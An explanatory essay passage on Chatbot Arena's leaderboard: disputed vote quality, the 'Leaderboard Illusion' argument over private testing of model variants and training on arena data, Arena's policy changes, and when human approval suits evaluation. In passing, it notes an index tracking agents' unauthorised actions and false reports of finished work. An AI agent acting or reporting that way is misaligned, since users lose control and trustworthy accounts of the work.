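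Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the matter, reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer with a made-up quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is surprisingly high. With ties left out, a coin toss would disagree with about half the votes, and GPT-4 disagreed with only 13% in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. The chatbots have since become more alike, which makes the votes harder to match, but Surge AI's reviewers may also have applied a different standard from the voters.

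### The dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh and colleagues argue that some companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can release the one that voters like best and keep the other scores private.

Testing several versions of a model and choosing the one with the highest score can raise that score in two ways. If a company tests ten identical copies of a model, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best copy will score about 15 points too high on average, but new votes will gradually remove this advantage. If the versions really differ in how much voters like them, choosing the best one gives the company a lasting advantage, though that version may not be more accurate.

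Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but they give it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In both experiments, the margins of error overlapped, so luck could explain the differences.

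The site's operators replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between the versions' scores. Arena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises a score by only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead to winning 64%. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help companies find their best model.

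This answers the objection about luck, but it assumes that the model voters like best is the best model. Willison was disappointed with the operators' response because he thought it avoided the main problem, which is that companies could test dozens of models and hide all but the best result.

The two sides also disagree about training on data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, varying how much of the training data came from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

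| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the data helps a model do well on the site without making it better in general. Arena objects that GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred them. The model may also have become better at the kinds of questions people ask on the site, which a multiple-choice test might not measure. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the site that Arena runs.

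Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The new votes help correct a score that was high by chance, but the policy doesn't include the ban on withdrawing scores or the fixed limit on private versions that Singh and colleagues asked for. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired, which they also requested.

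Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other improvements. In July 2025, the site strengthened its filters against repeated questions and questions designed to reveal which chatbot is answering. It later began removing votes from people with unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in a new type of comparison, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose chatbot the user was already talking to.

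Arena has also started to use measures other than votes. In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents that includes signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces. An index added in October measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work, so an agent can lose credit for a mistake its user never noticed.

### When approval is the right measure

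For some purposes, a test should measure people's approval. Arena argues that understanding people's preferences is critical to evaluating AI systems made for human use. If someone asks for a funny birthday poem, their opinion is better evidence of success than an expert's. Length and formatting can help make an answer useful, so removing their effect could make the measure worse.

This defence works best when the voters resemble the people who will use the system. Users of Chatbot Arena tend to be software developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations from the site, with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. These users' votes may be a poor guide to what literature students want.

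The timing of votes also matters. A user can tell immediately whether a reply is pleasant, but may need weeks to find out whether its advice was good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later approval is better evidence of usefulness, though people may never learn that they received bad advice.

A single answer can need both human votes and an expert check. Someone who has cooked a recipe can judge whether the instructions were clear and the food was to their taste. But if the recipe is for preserving vegetables at home, their approval is weak evidence that the method reliably kills dangerous bacteria, so a food safety specialist should check that part even if many people liked the recipe.
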